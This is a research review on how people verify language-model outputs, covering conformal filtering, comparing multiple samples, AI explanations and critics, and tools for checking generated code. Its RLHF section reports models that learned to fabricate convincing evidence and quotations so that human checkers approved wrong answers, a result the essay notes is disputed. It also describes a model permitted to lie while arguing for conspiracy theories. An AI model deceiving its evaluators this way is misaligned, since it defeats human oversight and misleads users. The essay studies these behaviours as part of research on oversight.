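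$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose nine calibration outputs need thresholds of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the user accepts a failure rate of 20%. The formula gives position 8, so the threshold is 0.7.

A new output of the same kind will also need its own threshold. If the output is interchangeable with the nine earlier ones, its threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. That threshold therefore has an eight in ten chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case a threshold of 0.7 removes every error. This limits the share of outputs that contain any error, which is stricter than limiting the share of claims that are wrong.

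The argument works for any confidence score, but a poor score makes the software delete more. If many calibration outputs contain errors that the model repeats with full confidence, the threshold has to be so high that the software deletes almost everything. In tests with GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto kept most of the claims while raising the share of outputs without errors from 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for questions typed into a search engine, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems.

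The guarantee holds only on average, over prompts like those in the calibration data. An overall rate of 90% could consist of 95% on the most common nine-tenths of requests and 45% on the rest. A user with an unusual request can't tell which rate applies to her, and if the calibration data included nothing like her request, she has no guarantee. Benchmarks have the same coverage problem, since they also require someone to collect and score examples of what people will ask.

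Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models that had reference texts to work from. The guarantee did not hold when the questions differed from the calibration data or when the input contained distracting material. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets and found that changing the temperature, or the precision with which the computer stores the model's numbers, could also break the calibration, even when the tasks stayed the same. A hospital department that writes one kind of summary could calibrate on its own checked examples, but it would have to repeat the work whenever the provider changed the system.

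Deletion also makes outputs less informative. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no errors, and Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty or trivial answers. They propose also measuring whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. Deleting a claim, such as a step in a calculation, can also make later claims hard to follow. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead favours whole outputs whose claims score well, and reports more useful results than deleting claims afterwards, especially when claims depend on each other. This method still needs calibration data to set the threshold.

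For the prescribing doctor, deleting a line could be more dangerous than marking it. Suppose the note about her patient's drug reaction is ambiguous, so the summary's line about it gets a low score. A mark would draw her attention to the line and might lead her to open the note. A filter would delete the line, leaving a summary that is free of errors but does not mention the reaction.

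## Does seeing several answers side by side help?

Semantic entropy compares ten answers and gives the user a single number, but a tool could show the answers instead. Suppose a student asks a language model to rewrite an email requesting a later start date for an internship. She may not notice that a single version apologises twice, but if she gets nine versions and only three apologise, she can see that the apology is optional and decide whether she wants it.

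People can use several answers to find factual errors or to choose among acceptable versions. If one answer says that a museum opened in 1921 and another says 1923, at least one is wrong, and the reader knows to check the date. If a student asks for several drafts of an email, the drafts may contain no errors, and more variety gives the student more to choose from.

Most chatbots show one answer at a time. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Swoopes and colleagues in which seeing a single response encouraged undue trust, while seeing several helped people understand that what a model writes depends partly on chance.

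### Checking each claim against other samples

Comparing answers by hand is hard work. In *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023), five people answered questions about biographies that a model had written. The participants could generate as many versions as they liked, but nobody generated more than five per question. One said that even with ten versions, they would read only three, picked at random.

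The researchers therefore built RELIC, which does much of the comparison automatically:

1. The software sends the user's prompt to the model repeatedly. It displays one answer and keeps the others, usually 20, as samples.
2. A language model splits the displayed answer into short claims, such as "Rodrigo Hernández is Spanish", and turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?"
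3. A second model looks for the answer to each question in every sample.
4. A third model groups the answers by meaning and compares each group with the claim.

A small bar above each key word shows how many samples support it (in blue) and how many contradict it (in orange). The empty part of the bar represents samples that don't mention the point. Clicking on the word opens a list of alternatives, with the sentences they came from. The user can also edit the text and see how the bars change.

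Ten people used RELIC to correct a biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic lawn flamingo. Some made doubtful claims vaguer. For example, one person changed the year Featherstone entered a hall of fame from 2007 to "2000s", because every alternative was later than 2000. Some deleted claims that most samples didn't mention, while others kept them unless a sample contradicted them.

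Deleting them would remove many true claims. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on biographies by two OpenAI models, InstructGPT and an early ChatGPT. On average, only 56% and 63% of the samples supported a true claim, while 16% and 28% supported a false one. The method worked less well on the newer model, with an AUROC of 0.764 for ChatGPT and 0.856 for InstructGPT.

The user study had no comparison group and didn't count the errors people found, so it's unclear whether RELIC improves checking. One participant said, "I felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue." That comfort could be misplaced, because a blue bar means only that the text matches what the model usually writes. RELIC also checks only the claims in the displayed answer. If the doctor's summary left out the drug reaction and 12 of the 20 samples mentioned it, the bars wouldn't show the omission.

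*CheckEmbed* (2024) describes a simpler automatic method that compares whole answers. A model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software measures how similar the lists are and shows the results as a heatmap, a coloured grid with one cell per pair of answers. If one answer differs from all the others, its row stands out. The paper reports better accuracy and speed than several earlier methods on tasks such as extracting terms from long legal documents. But users can't tell from a single similarity score which claim to doubt, and two long reports that differ only in one date would probably be scored as almost identical.

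### Four answers that agree on the wrong year

Cheng and colleagues also examined the 300 claims labelled false that had the most support from other samples. People had mislabelled more than half of them, which were actually true, so agreement is some evidence of truth. But 128 of the claims really were false, including one that gave the actor Chadwick Boseman's birth year as 1977 instead of 1976.

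Suppose a user asks a model about Boseman five times and gets these answers:

| Answer | Year | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Chadwick Boseman was born in 1977. | 1977 | No |
| The actor Chadwick Boseman was born on 29 November 1977. | 1977 | No |
| Boseman's year of birth is 1976. | 1976 | Yes |
| Born in 1977, Boseman became a film actor. | 1977 | No |
| He was born in November 1977. | 1977 | No |

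If she takes the majority answer, she gets the wrong year. A majority vote among five independent witnesses who are each usually right would be fairly reliable, but these answers all come from one model, so their agreement reflects what that model tends to write. A confidence score based on agreement has the same problem, since the semantic entropy here is 0.50, lower than the 0.80 in the earlier museum example.

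Sampling more answers can make a majority vote more likely to be wrong. If the model writes the wrong year, 1977, with a probability of 0.8 and the correct year, 1976, otherwise, 1977 wins the vote 94% of the time with five answers and 99.9% of the time with 21.

The answers are more useful if she treats any disagreement as a reason to look up the date. The chance that five answers include both years is

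$$1 - 0.8^5 - 0.2^5 \approx 0.67$$

With two answers it is 32%, and with one she can't see any disagreement.

### What readers do when answers conflict

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to conflicting answers. They asked 252 online participants which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After answering, each person read one, two or three passages, supposedly from an AI assistant, and answered three questions about them. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Participants could not look anything up.

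People tended to switch to the answer most of the passages gave, even when their own first answer was right. The table shows how many people switched to the majority answer after first giving a different one. The first column of results includes people who read only one passage.

| | All passages agreed | Two of three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from the right answer to the wrong one | 18 of 19 | 11 of 16 |
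| Switched from the wrong answer to the right one | 36 of 38 | 27 of 38 |

A dissenting passage made people less likely to switch, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. So it seems to have reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The numbers are small, especially for people who began with the right answer.

Conflicting passages also lowered people's ratings of the AI's ability. Average comprehension scores were about the same whether the passages agreed or conflicted, but after Lee and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as how many passages were correct, conflict was associated with better comprehension. One participant reported thinking harder about the text because the answers differed.

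This benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. The researchers suggest that a third passage gave people more to read and let them settle the conflict by counting how many passages gave each answer. One participant was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages." With two conflicting passages there is no majority, so readers have to decide another way.

Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. This fits their finding that people rated the AI lower when they saw more than one passage, however accurate the AI was. It fits less well with their simulation of models of different accuracy, in which seeing two passages helped comprehension more as the model improved. The recommendation is also based on a single question. In everyday use, people who noticed a conflict could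 look up the answer, which might make conflicting answers much more useful.

### Choosing among acceptable versions

When every version is acceptable, the user needs to see how they differ, not which one is true. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface for comparing tens to hundreds of outputs without hiding any of the text. The interface can highlight long phrases that several outputs share, or the five most distinctive words in each output.

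Its main feature, Positional Diction Clustering, groups sentences from different outputs that use similar words and appear at similar points in the text. The similarity of two sentences *X* and *Y* is

$$\frac{|X \text{ in } Y| + |Y \text{ in } X|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

where |*X* in *Y*| is the number of words in *X* that also appear in *Y*, and |*X*| is the number of words in *X*. For example, "I would like to start in July" and "I hope to start in July" have 7 and 6 words and share 5, so their similarity is 10/13, or about 0.77.

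In one layout, the outputs appear in a grid and matching sentences have the same colour. Another lists matching sentences under one another and greys out repeated words, so the student could see every version of her email's opening line together. One user called this "shopping cart" mode because he could pick the best version of each sentence. A user looking at possible confusion between trademarks found this layout less helpful because she needed the surrounding text to understand what a sentence meant.

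Gero and colleagues compared the interface with a plain list of outputs in a study of 24 graduate students, who used both. In one task, participants chose and edited one of nine rewritten emails. They did equally well with both interfaces, probably because nine emails are easy to read in full. In the other task, they looked for differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They found more differences with the new interface, but took an average of 9.7 minutes, compared with 8.8 with the list. The extra time may explain some of the gain, and the researchers suggest that the interface kept people engaged for longer.

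Reif and colleagues show less of the text at once. Their tool, GROVE, turns each output into a chain of words and merges words from different outputs if they are identical or similar in meaning and appear at about the same point. Each output becomes a path through the resulting graph, and the paths join where the outputs are similar and branch where they differ. Words that appear in more outputs are larger. Users can still read the original texts in a list.

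The graph can reveal that the model offers less choice than it seems to. When the researchers asked for short biographies of an invented historical figure, most were about someone named Elara. Someone who saw only one biography might have thought the name was original. A model asked to name a Greek god or goddess kept answering Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. A user who asks again may therefore get the same idea in different words and never see other good ones.

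Before building GROVE, its developers interviewed 13 people who used language models in their research. Many looked at five to ten outputs to get a sense of how a model behaved, but found long blocks of text overwhelming. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand.

The researchers then compared the graph with a plain list in three online studies. The table includes only people who completed the task with both.

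| Task | People | More accurate with | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets of outputs is more varied | 36 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer detailed questions about 20 outputs | 26 | List | 6 points |
| Find specific differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List | 10 points |

In all three studies, people said the graph helped them understand the range of outputs better, but in two of the studies they were less accurate when they used it. None of the studies tested whether people could find factual errors. A list would probably work better for that, because finding errors depends on details such as dates. The graph also becomes unreadable when outputs are long and very different, as with stories about Seattle.

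Another approach is to ask the model directly for varied answers. Luminate, a system that *Evalet* (2025) describes, has the model write versions that differ along key dimensions, then arranges them by those dimensions so that writers can explore them. *Evalet* itself compares fragments of many outputs, one criterion at a time.

### Small samples and reading time

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a few outputs. Reif and colleagues cite a study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues in which people writing prompts often generalised from a single output. Some stopped as soon as the model did what they wanted once, and others gave up on a promising prompt after one failure. One person in Cheng's early interviews tended to trust the model if the first three samples agreed. But in the Boseman example, three samples would all give the wrong year 51% of the time.

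Small samples also miss rare failures. In one of Gero's case studies, a woman working on journalistic feedback found that her prompt failed once in 50 outputs, which would have broken the web application she was planning. If the true failure rate is 2%, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 18% with ten outputs and 64% with 50. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 149 outputs. Rare failures matter to someone who will use the same prompt thousands of times, but not to the student with the email, who needs only one good version.

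If the analyst reads 250 words a minute, she needs 20 minutes to read five versions of a 1,000-word report, and she still has to compare their claims. Software like RELIC could compare them for her, but checking 40 claims against 20 samples would take 800 comparisons, and she would still need to check the claims on which the samples disagreed. For a single fact, such as the year Boseman was born, opening a reliable source is quicker than reading five answers, and it can also reveal an error that all five share.

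## Do explanations and critiques from an AI help people catch errors?

Instead of comparing several answers, a user can ask an AI to explain or check the one she has. Suppose a model's market report gives a company's sales growth as 12%, when in fact only its European sales grew that much. An analyst might get any of these kinds of help:

- The same model writes a justification, such as "The annual report gives growth of 12%, driven by new shops."
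- A second model gives a verdict, such as "This claim is supported."
- A second model lists possible faults, such as "The 12% may cover only Europe. See the table on page 40."
- One or two models write arguments for both sides, that the figure is right and that it is wrong.

An AI critic is a model that comments on or argues about whether another model's output is correct, for a human reader. A list of possible faults shows the analyst what to look up, but a justification or verdict alone is one more model-written text that she has to decide whether to believe.

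### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared an AI explanation with two ways of showing people the source. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned them to three groups of 54. Each person judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, the answers gave the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

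On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One article described protecting the capercaillie, a large grouse, by feeding its predators. The correct main finding was that this cut the share of nests lost to predators from 53% to 22%. The wrong version gave the finding as a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in sightings of predators.

One group could open the full article as a PDF. The second saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the third saw an AI explanation. The second and third groups could not open the article. The first four rows of the table are the study's results, and the last two are calculated from them.

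| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers rejected (derived) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted (derived) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

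The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that all three kinds of support worked about equally well. The acceptance rates show that they did not. If *d* is the share of wrong answers that people rejected and *r* is the share of right answers that they accepted, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.7r + 0.3d$$

$$\text{acceptance} = 0.7r + 0.3(1-d)$$

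Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives the error detection rate:

$$d = 0.5 + \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance}}{0.6}$$

For the group with AI explanations, this is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.6, or about 40%. They missed more than twice as many errors as the group with the full article but rejected far fewer right answers, so the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly the same.

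The derived rates are approximate because 30% was only the average share of wrong answers. They fit Irons and colleagues' separate analysis of the wrong answers alone, in which the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups, by 1.18 standard deviations compared with the full-article group and 1.78 compared with the passages group.

People in the explanation group were about as confident in their judgements as everyone else. They also trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. But their trust in the AI that had produced the answers rose.

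Most of the difference came from the longer answers. The three groups were about equally accurate on the location and the technology. On the lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations, and the explanation group accepted far more answers than either other group. Irons and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, but it matters here because open-ended outputs are more like the summaries than like a place name.

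The study has limits that probably make the explanations look less helpful than they could be. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data. The model had extracted all 15 original answers correctly, so the researchers asked it for plausible wrong ones. Most importantly, the researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had actually prompted the model to justify the answer, so most of the explanations were one-sided. For some wrong answers, the model explained why they were wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. A second model instructed to look for faults might have helped participants more.

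### When the explanation is wrong

An earlier experiment had a similar result with explanations that the model had not been told to slant. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, with 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and half were true. GPT-3.5 read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim, then judged whether the claim was true and explained why. Its verdict was right 78% of the time. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when GPT-3.5 was right and when it was wrong.

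| What people saw | GPT-3.5's verdict was right | GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both the passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), but they took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages. Adding the explanation to the passages saved no time. Each group had only 16 people, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

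Some people did reject the wrong explanations, most often because the text contradicted itself. One claim was a flowery way of saying that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called it false but then wrote that Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx, a contradiction that a reader could catch without knowing anything about Hughes.

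In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and links to sources separately. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, with answers from an imaginary model. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
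| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Unlike links, explanations made people agree more with wrong answers as well as right ones. (People agreed more with wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers didn't control where the contradictions appeared, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

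Links that participants never opened don't seem to have led them to accept more errors in this study, although they chose for themselves whether to click. They opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who hadn't clicked still gave the right answer 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% when there were no links and 37.0% for those who clicked. The links did raise confidence, even in wrong answers. All of them led to real and mostly accurate pages, which many citations don't.

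These experiments fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only when it makes an answer easier to verify. A contradiction makes an answer easier to verify, as does a passage that people can compare with the claim, but a fluent and consistent explanation of a wrong answer does not.

### Do better models write explanations that are easier to check?

If readers catch errors mainly by noticing contradictions, they may catch fewer as models become more consistent. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure they call error verifiability, the degree to which a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

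To compute it, they first have raters judge each answer without the justification, and sort the answers by whether they were right and whether the raters judged them correctly. They then measure how often raters judge the answers in each group correctly with the justification. The percentages here are invented:

| | Raters judged it correctly without the justification | Raters misjudged it without the justification |
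|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 95% | 75% |
| Wrong answers | 70% | 20% |

The score is the unweighted average of the four groups, here 65%. Wrong answers count as much as right ones, so someone who accepted every answer would score 50% however accurate the model was. In this example, the justifications do little to help readers catch the wrong answers that already looked right, which are the ones they most need help with.

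In a small study, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The difference is about four of the 152 judgements in each condition, so it isn't good evidence that the reasoning did harm, and there is no sign that it helped. These students could solve many of the problems themselves, so they may have learned little from the reasoning.

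For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used three AI models as raters, which had agreed moderately well with the students. As two small models went through training, their accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points, but their error verifiability hardly changed and sometimes fell. One drop came after preference optimization, in which developers train a model towards the preferred answer in each pair. On school mathematics problems, the raters' success with the wrong answers that had fooled them before fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models also tended to have lower error verifiability.

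Part of this may be due to the questions rather than the explanations. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its errors are on hard questions, where they are harder to spot. Sorting the answers by how raters judged them without help only partly corrects for this. Still, the results don't support the hope that more accurate models will automatically be easier to check.

### Training models on human approval

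A more worrying possibility is that training might make wrong answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers because they sound good, this training rewards sounding good as well as being right.

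Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct. They could read the text, and they saw which answer a model had chosen and its argument for that answer. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

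After the training, people approved more outputs, although the models were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the researchers used ratings collected for this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when they used general ratings of chatbots. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. People did not seem to try less hard, since they used the full three minutes in both cases and spent slightly longer on the programs after the training.

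Wen and colleagues read the arguments to see what had changed. The models had invented evidence before the training, some of it irrelevant or nonsensical, but the evidence they invented afterwards was more convincing. In an argument about free access to research journals, a model made up a quotation full of economic figures, and the "statement and statistics" persuaded the reader. The arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent, which removed the contradictions that had helped readers before.

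This result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. If they are right, the study still shows that people under time pressure accept many well-argued wrong answers, but it is poor evidence that ordinary training makes models write such answers.

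A model can persuade people of falsehoods when told to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It moved average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative. But arguments against the theories produced more large changes of mind, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. So readers who see only one argument can't infer much from finding it persuasive, but a second text can reverse some of its effect if it was false.

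### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also train models to make their reasoning easier to check, which researchers call legibility training. In one version, the prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions and a weaker model judges them. The writer is rewarded in some rounds for correct solutions that the weaker model accepts, and in others for wrong solutions that it accepts. The weaker model then learns from those wrong solutions.

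Zhu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which this kind of training made reasoning easier for people to check, too. That work used school mathematics problems, where software can compare every solution with a known answer. A market report or a summary of a patient's record has no such answer key, so it is unclear how far the method extends. The training can also make the model less accurate, which researchers call the legibility tax.

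Rewriting the text afterwards takes fewer resources but seems to help less. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in a more professional style or in simpler language. None of these helped the AI raters consistently, and the simpler versions made errors in school mathematics harder to catch. Rewriting doubtful answers to sound less certain didn't help much, because the models often failed to identify which of their answers were wrong. Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues in which a more readable layout helped people find errors, so the effect of layout may differ between people and AI raters.

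### Critics that list faults

A list of possible faults is easier to act on than a verdict, because each item gives the reader something to look up. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to comment on faults in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reported that CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also described bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

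The researchers could make CriticGPT list more or fewer problems. Longer lists included more of the real bugs but also more false alarms, and no setting eliminated both missed bugs and false alarms. Suppose a critic gives the analyst five comments on a report, two of them right. If each takes three minutes to check, she finds an error every 7.5 minutes on average. A more thorough critique adds ten comments, only one of them right, so she spends another 30 minutes to find the third error. That would be worth it for an error that could lose her a client, but probably not for a misspelled name.

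CriticGPT is now an old model, and current ones would probably find more bugs. It is harder to tell whether critics help people catch errors that look convincing. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance for human checkers did not test it on subtle, misleading errors. A critic tested on easy errors can look useful even if it misses the same errors that people miss.

Zhu and colleagues had a model compare an answer with several alternative answers to the same question, then rewrite the justification to point out where the answers disagreed. This raised error verifiability by 2 to 8 percentage points on mathematics problems for all three models tested, but did not consistently help on factual questions. A model can often find an error in a calculation by comparing two versions, but if two versions give different dates, it may be unable to determine which is right.

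Error verifiability on factual questions rose by 3 to 9 points when the researchers brought in more outside knowledge. They split each justification into claims, had a much stronger model check every claim, and added a note to any it judged wrong or impossible to verify. The raters were again AI models, and people may pay less attention to such notes. A user with access to the stronger model might also do better to ask it the question directly. But the comparison suggests that a critic helps when it has information the first model lacked, such as a document, a calculation or better knowledge of the subject.

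### Arguments for both sides

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, one group read two GPT-3.5 arguments side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. When the ordinary explanation was wrong, this group's accuracy was 56%, compared with 35% for people who read only that explanation. When the ordinary explanation was right, the group reading both arguments was less accurate, at 73% compared with 87%.

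From these figures, we can estimate when two-sided arguments lead to more right decisions. If *q* is the share of claims on which the ordinary explanation is right, the two forms give equal accuracy when

$$0.87q + 0.35(1-q) = 0.73q + 0.56(1-q)$$

which gives *q* = 0.6. By this rough estimate, two-sided arguments raise accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. The same calculation for the Wikipedia passages gives about 70%. Most current models are right more often than that on everyday questions, so a single explanation would usually win on accuracy. It would still leave more errors undetected, which matters more if errors are expensive.

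The participants' comments suggest why the two-sided arguments did not help more. In about 42% of cases, people chose the side that seemed more convincing. This works badly if the model can write a convincing argument for a false claim. One false claim ranked Joe Torre third in wins among baseball managers. The argument in favour repeated this ranking, and the argument against put him fifth. A reader with no source could not tell which ranking was wrong.

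In another 27% of cases, both arguments supported the same answer. One claim was about the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, and even the argument for the claim mentioned more than one sled. The format worked well in these cases because the model could not argue for the false side without revealing that it was false, but a better model might be able to.

Access to evidence seems to help people catch errors. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a text that the judges could not read. The models could quote the text, and software marked which quotations were real. People judged the answers more accurately after these debates than without them. The judges of the claim about Joe Torre had no such marks, and one real quotation would have shown them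 whether the claim was true.

### Choosing between an explanation and the source

We can use the CSIRO results to estimate how much time someone who has to check many outputs would lose under each of these choices. Suppose the analyst from earlier and her colleagues check 1,000 answers at the detection rates derived above. Her model makes a serious error in 5% of cases, and she loses 400 minutes for each missed error and 20 for each false alarm.

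| | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, out of 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 950 | 151 | 18 |
| Judgements that are right | 84% | 95% |
| Time lost to both kinds of mistake | about 6,900 minutes | about 12,300 minutes |

With explanations, she would be right more often but lose almost twice as much time. They would save her about two hours of reading, which hardly changes the comparison. Passages are the better choice as long as a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm. For a list of baby names or a first draft, a missed error probably does less harm than that, and a quick explanation is good enough. The estimate assumes that people would catch the same share of errors at 5% as at 30%, but they would probably catch a smaller share at 5%.

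A model's justification of its own answer helps the reader understand the answer, but it is a weak way to check it unless the reader can test the steps. A second model's verdict is more useful if that model has better information and if someone has measured how often it is wrong on similar work. Arguments for and against an answer suit questions that the first model often gets wrong, provided the reader can see real evidence for each side. Lists of faults look the most promising for a reader who can open the source, though the best evidence that they help comes from code.

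A doctor prescribing an antibiotic could ask an AI critic to search the patient's record for any reason to avoid the drug and to link each reason to the original note. She could confirm any reaction it found in seconds, but if it found none, she would have to read the whole record to be sure it hadn't missed one.

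## How can people check code, calculations and proofs they cannot easily read?

People can use a computer to check code, calculations and formal proofs because it can follow them exactly as written. The analyst can run a spreadsheet formula from a model even if she doesn't understand it. If she knows that one shop sold 40 coats in May and 60 in June, she can see whether the formula gives 100 for that shop. By contrast, if an AI critic tells her that a sales figure may be wrong, she still has to look it up.

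Running a program shows what it does with particular data, but someone still has to know what it should have done. The help people need with this is different for a spreadsheet user who never sees the code, a programmer choosing between five versions of a function, and a mathematician reading a new theorem.

### A column of initials, described in words

Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *ColDeco*, give the example of Kim, a data analyst who wants to add people's initials to a spreadsheet as part of a unique identifier. Kim asks for a column that joins the first character of each part of the name. A model writes this line of Python:

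```
df["Abbreviation"] = df["First Name"].str[0] + df["Middle Name"].str[0] + df["Last Name"].str[0]
```

Each `.str[0]` takes the first letter of a name. The spreadsheet runs the code without showing it to Kim, and the first few results look right, such as CMF for Christopher Michael Fleming. But William Smith has no middle name. When this program joins letters to a missing value, the result is also missing, so William gets no initials instead of WS.

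Kim could try to check the program by reading a description of it. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called grounded abstraction matching, which translates the generated code back into plain steps. The user can edit the steps and send them back to the model as a new request. Ordinary software writes the steps by analysing the code and filling in templates, so they describe what the code does, which a model's explanation of its own answer may not.

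For Kim's request, the description says that the new column takes the first character of the first, middle and last names. This is accurate and matches what Kim asked for, so Kim can't tell from it that the program fails for William. The description would have exposed a different error, such as the program leaving out the middle name.

The method works best when the model has misunderstood the request. In the user study by Liu and colleagues, one participant asked how many Super Bowls, the championship games of American football, the city of New Orleans had won. The program counted the games played in New Orleans. The number was plausible, but the first step, "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans", showed the mistake, and the participant changed the step to select the games that the New Orleans Saints had won.

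In another example, a journalist asks for the average length of each astronaut's missions. The program divides total hours in space by the number of times "STS", the code for a space shuttle flight, appears in the list of missions. Astronauts with no shuttle flights get empty cells, which leads the journalist to read the program's steps. Joseph Acaba's row looks fine but is wrong. He spent 3,307 hours on two missions, and only one was a shuttle flight, so the program gives an average of 3,307 hours instead of 1,653.5. The journalist edits the step to count the commas in the list and add one, which corrects every row.

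The steps have to serve as both an explanation and a command, and these purposes can conflict. Python counts from zero, so a model may take "the item in position 1" to mean the second item rather than the first. The researchers added special rules to translate such numbers in both directions. When they gave the steps back to the model, the new code produced the same result as the original about 85% of the time. A user who approves the steps and runs them again therefore has about a one in seven chance of getting a different result.

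Twenty-four people tried the tool or an alternative that encouraged them to break the task into steps themselves and state what kind of result they expected. They took an average of 32.6 minutes with the translated steps and 27.9 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who saw the steps gained more confidence and felt more in control. But everyone completed all three tasks whichever tool they used, so the study can't show whether the steps help people catch errors they would otherwise accept.

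### Showing Kim the rows that fail

ColDeco adds two views of the data to the description. Kim can split the calculation into helper columns, which show its intermediate results in the spreadsheet:

| Name | First and middle letters | Last letter taken | Initials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Michael Fleming | CM | F | CMF |
| William Smith | EMPTY | S | EMPTY |

Kim can then split the "first and middle letters" column again and see that the program found the W but nothing for the middle name. ColDeco splits the expression at each plus sign and gives each part its own column.

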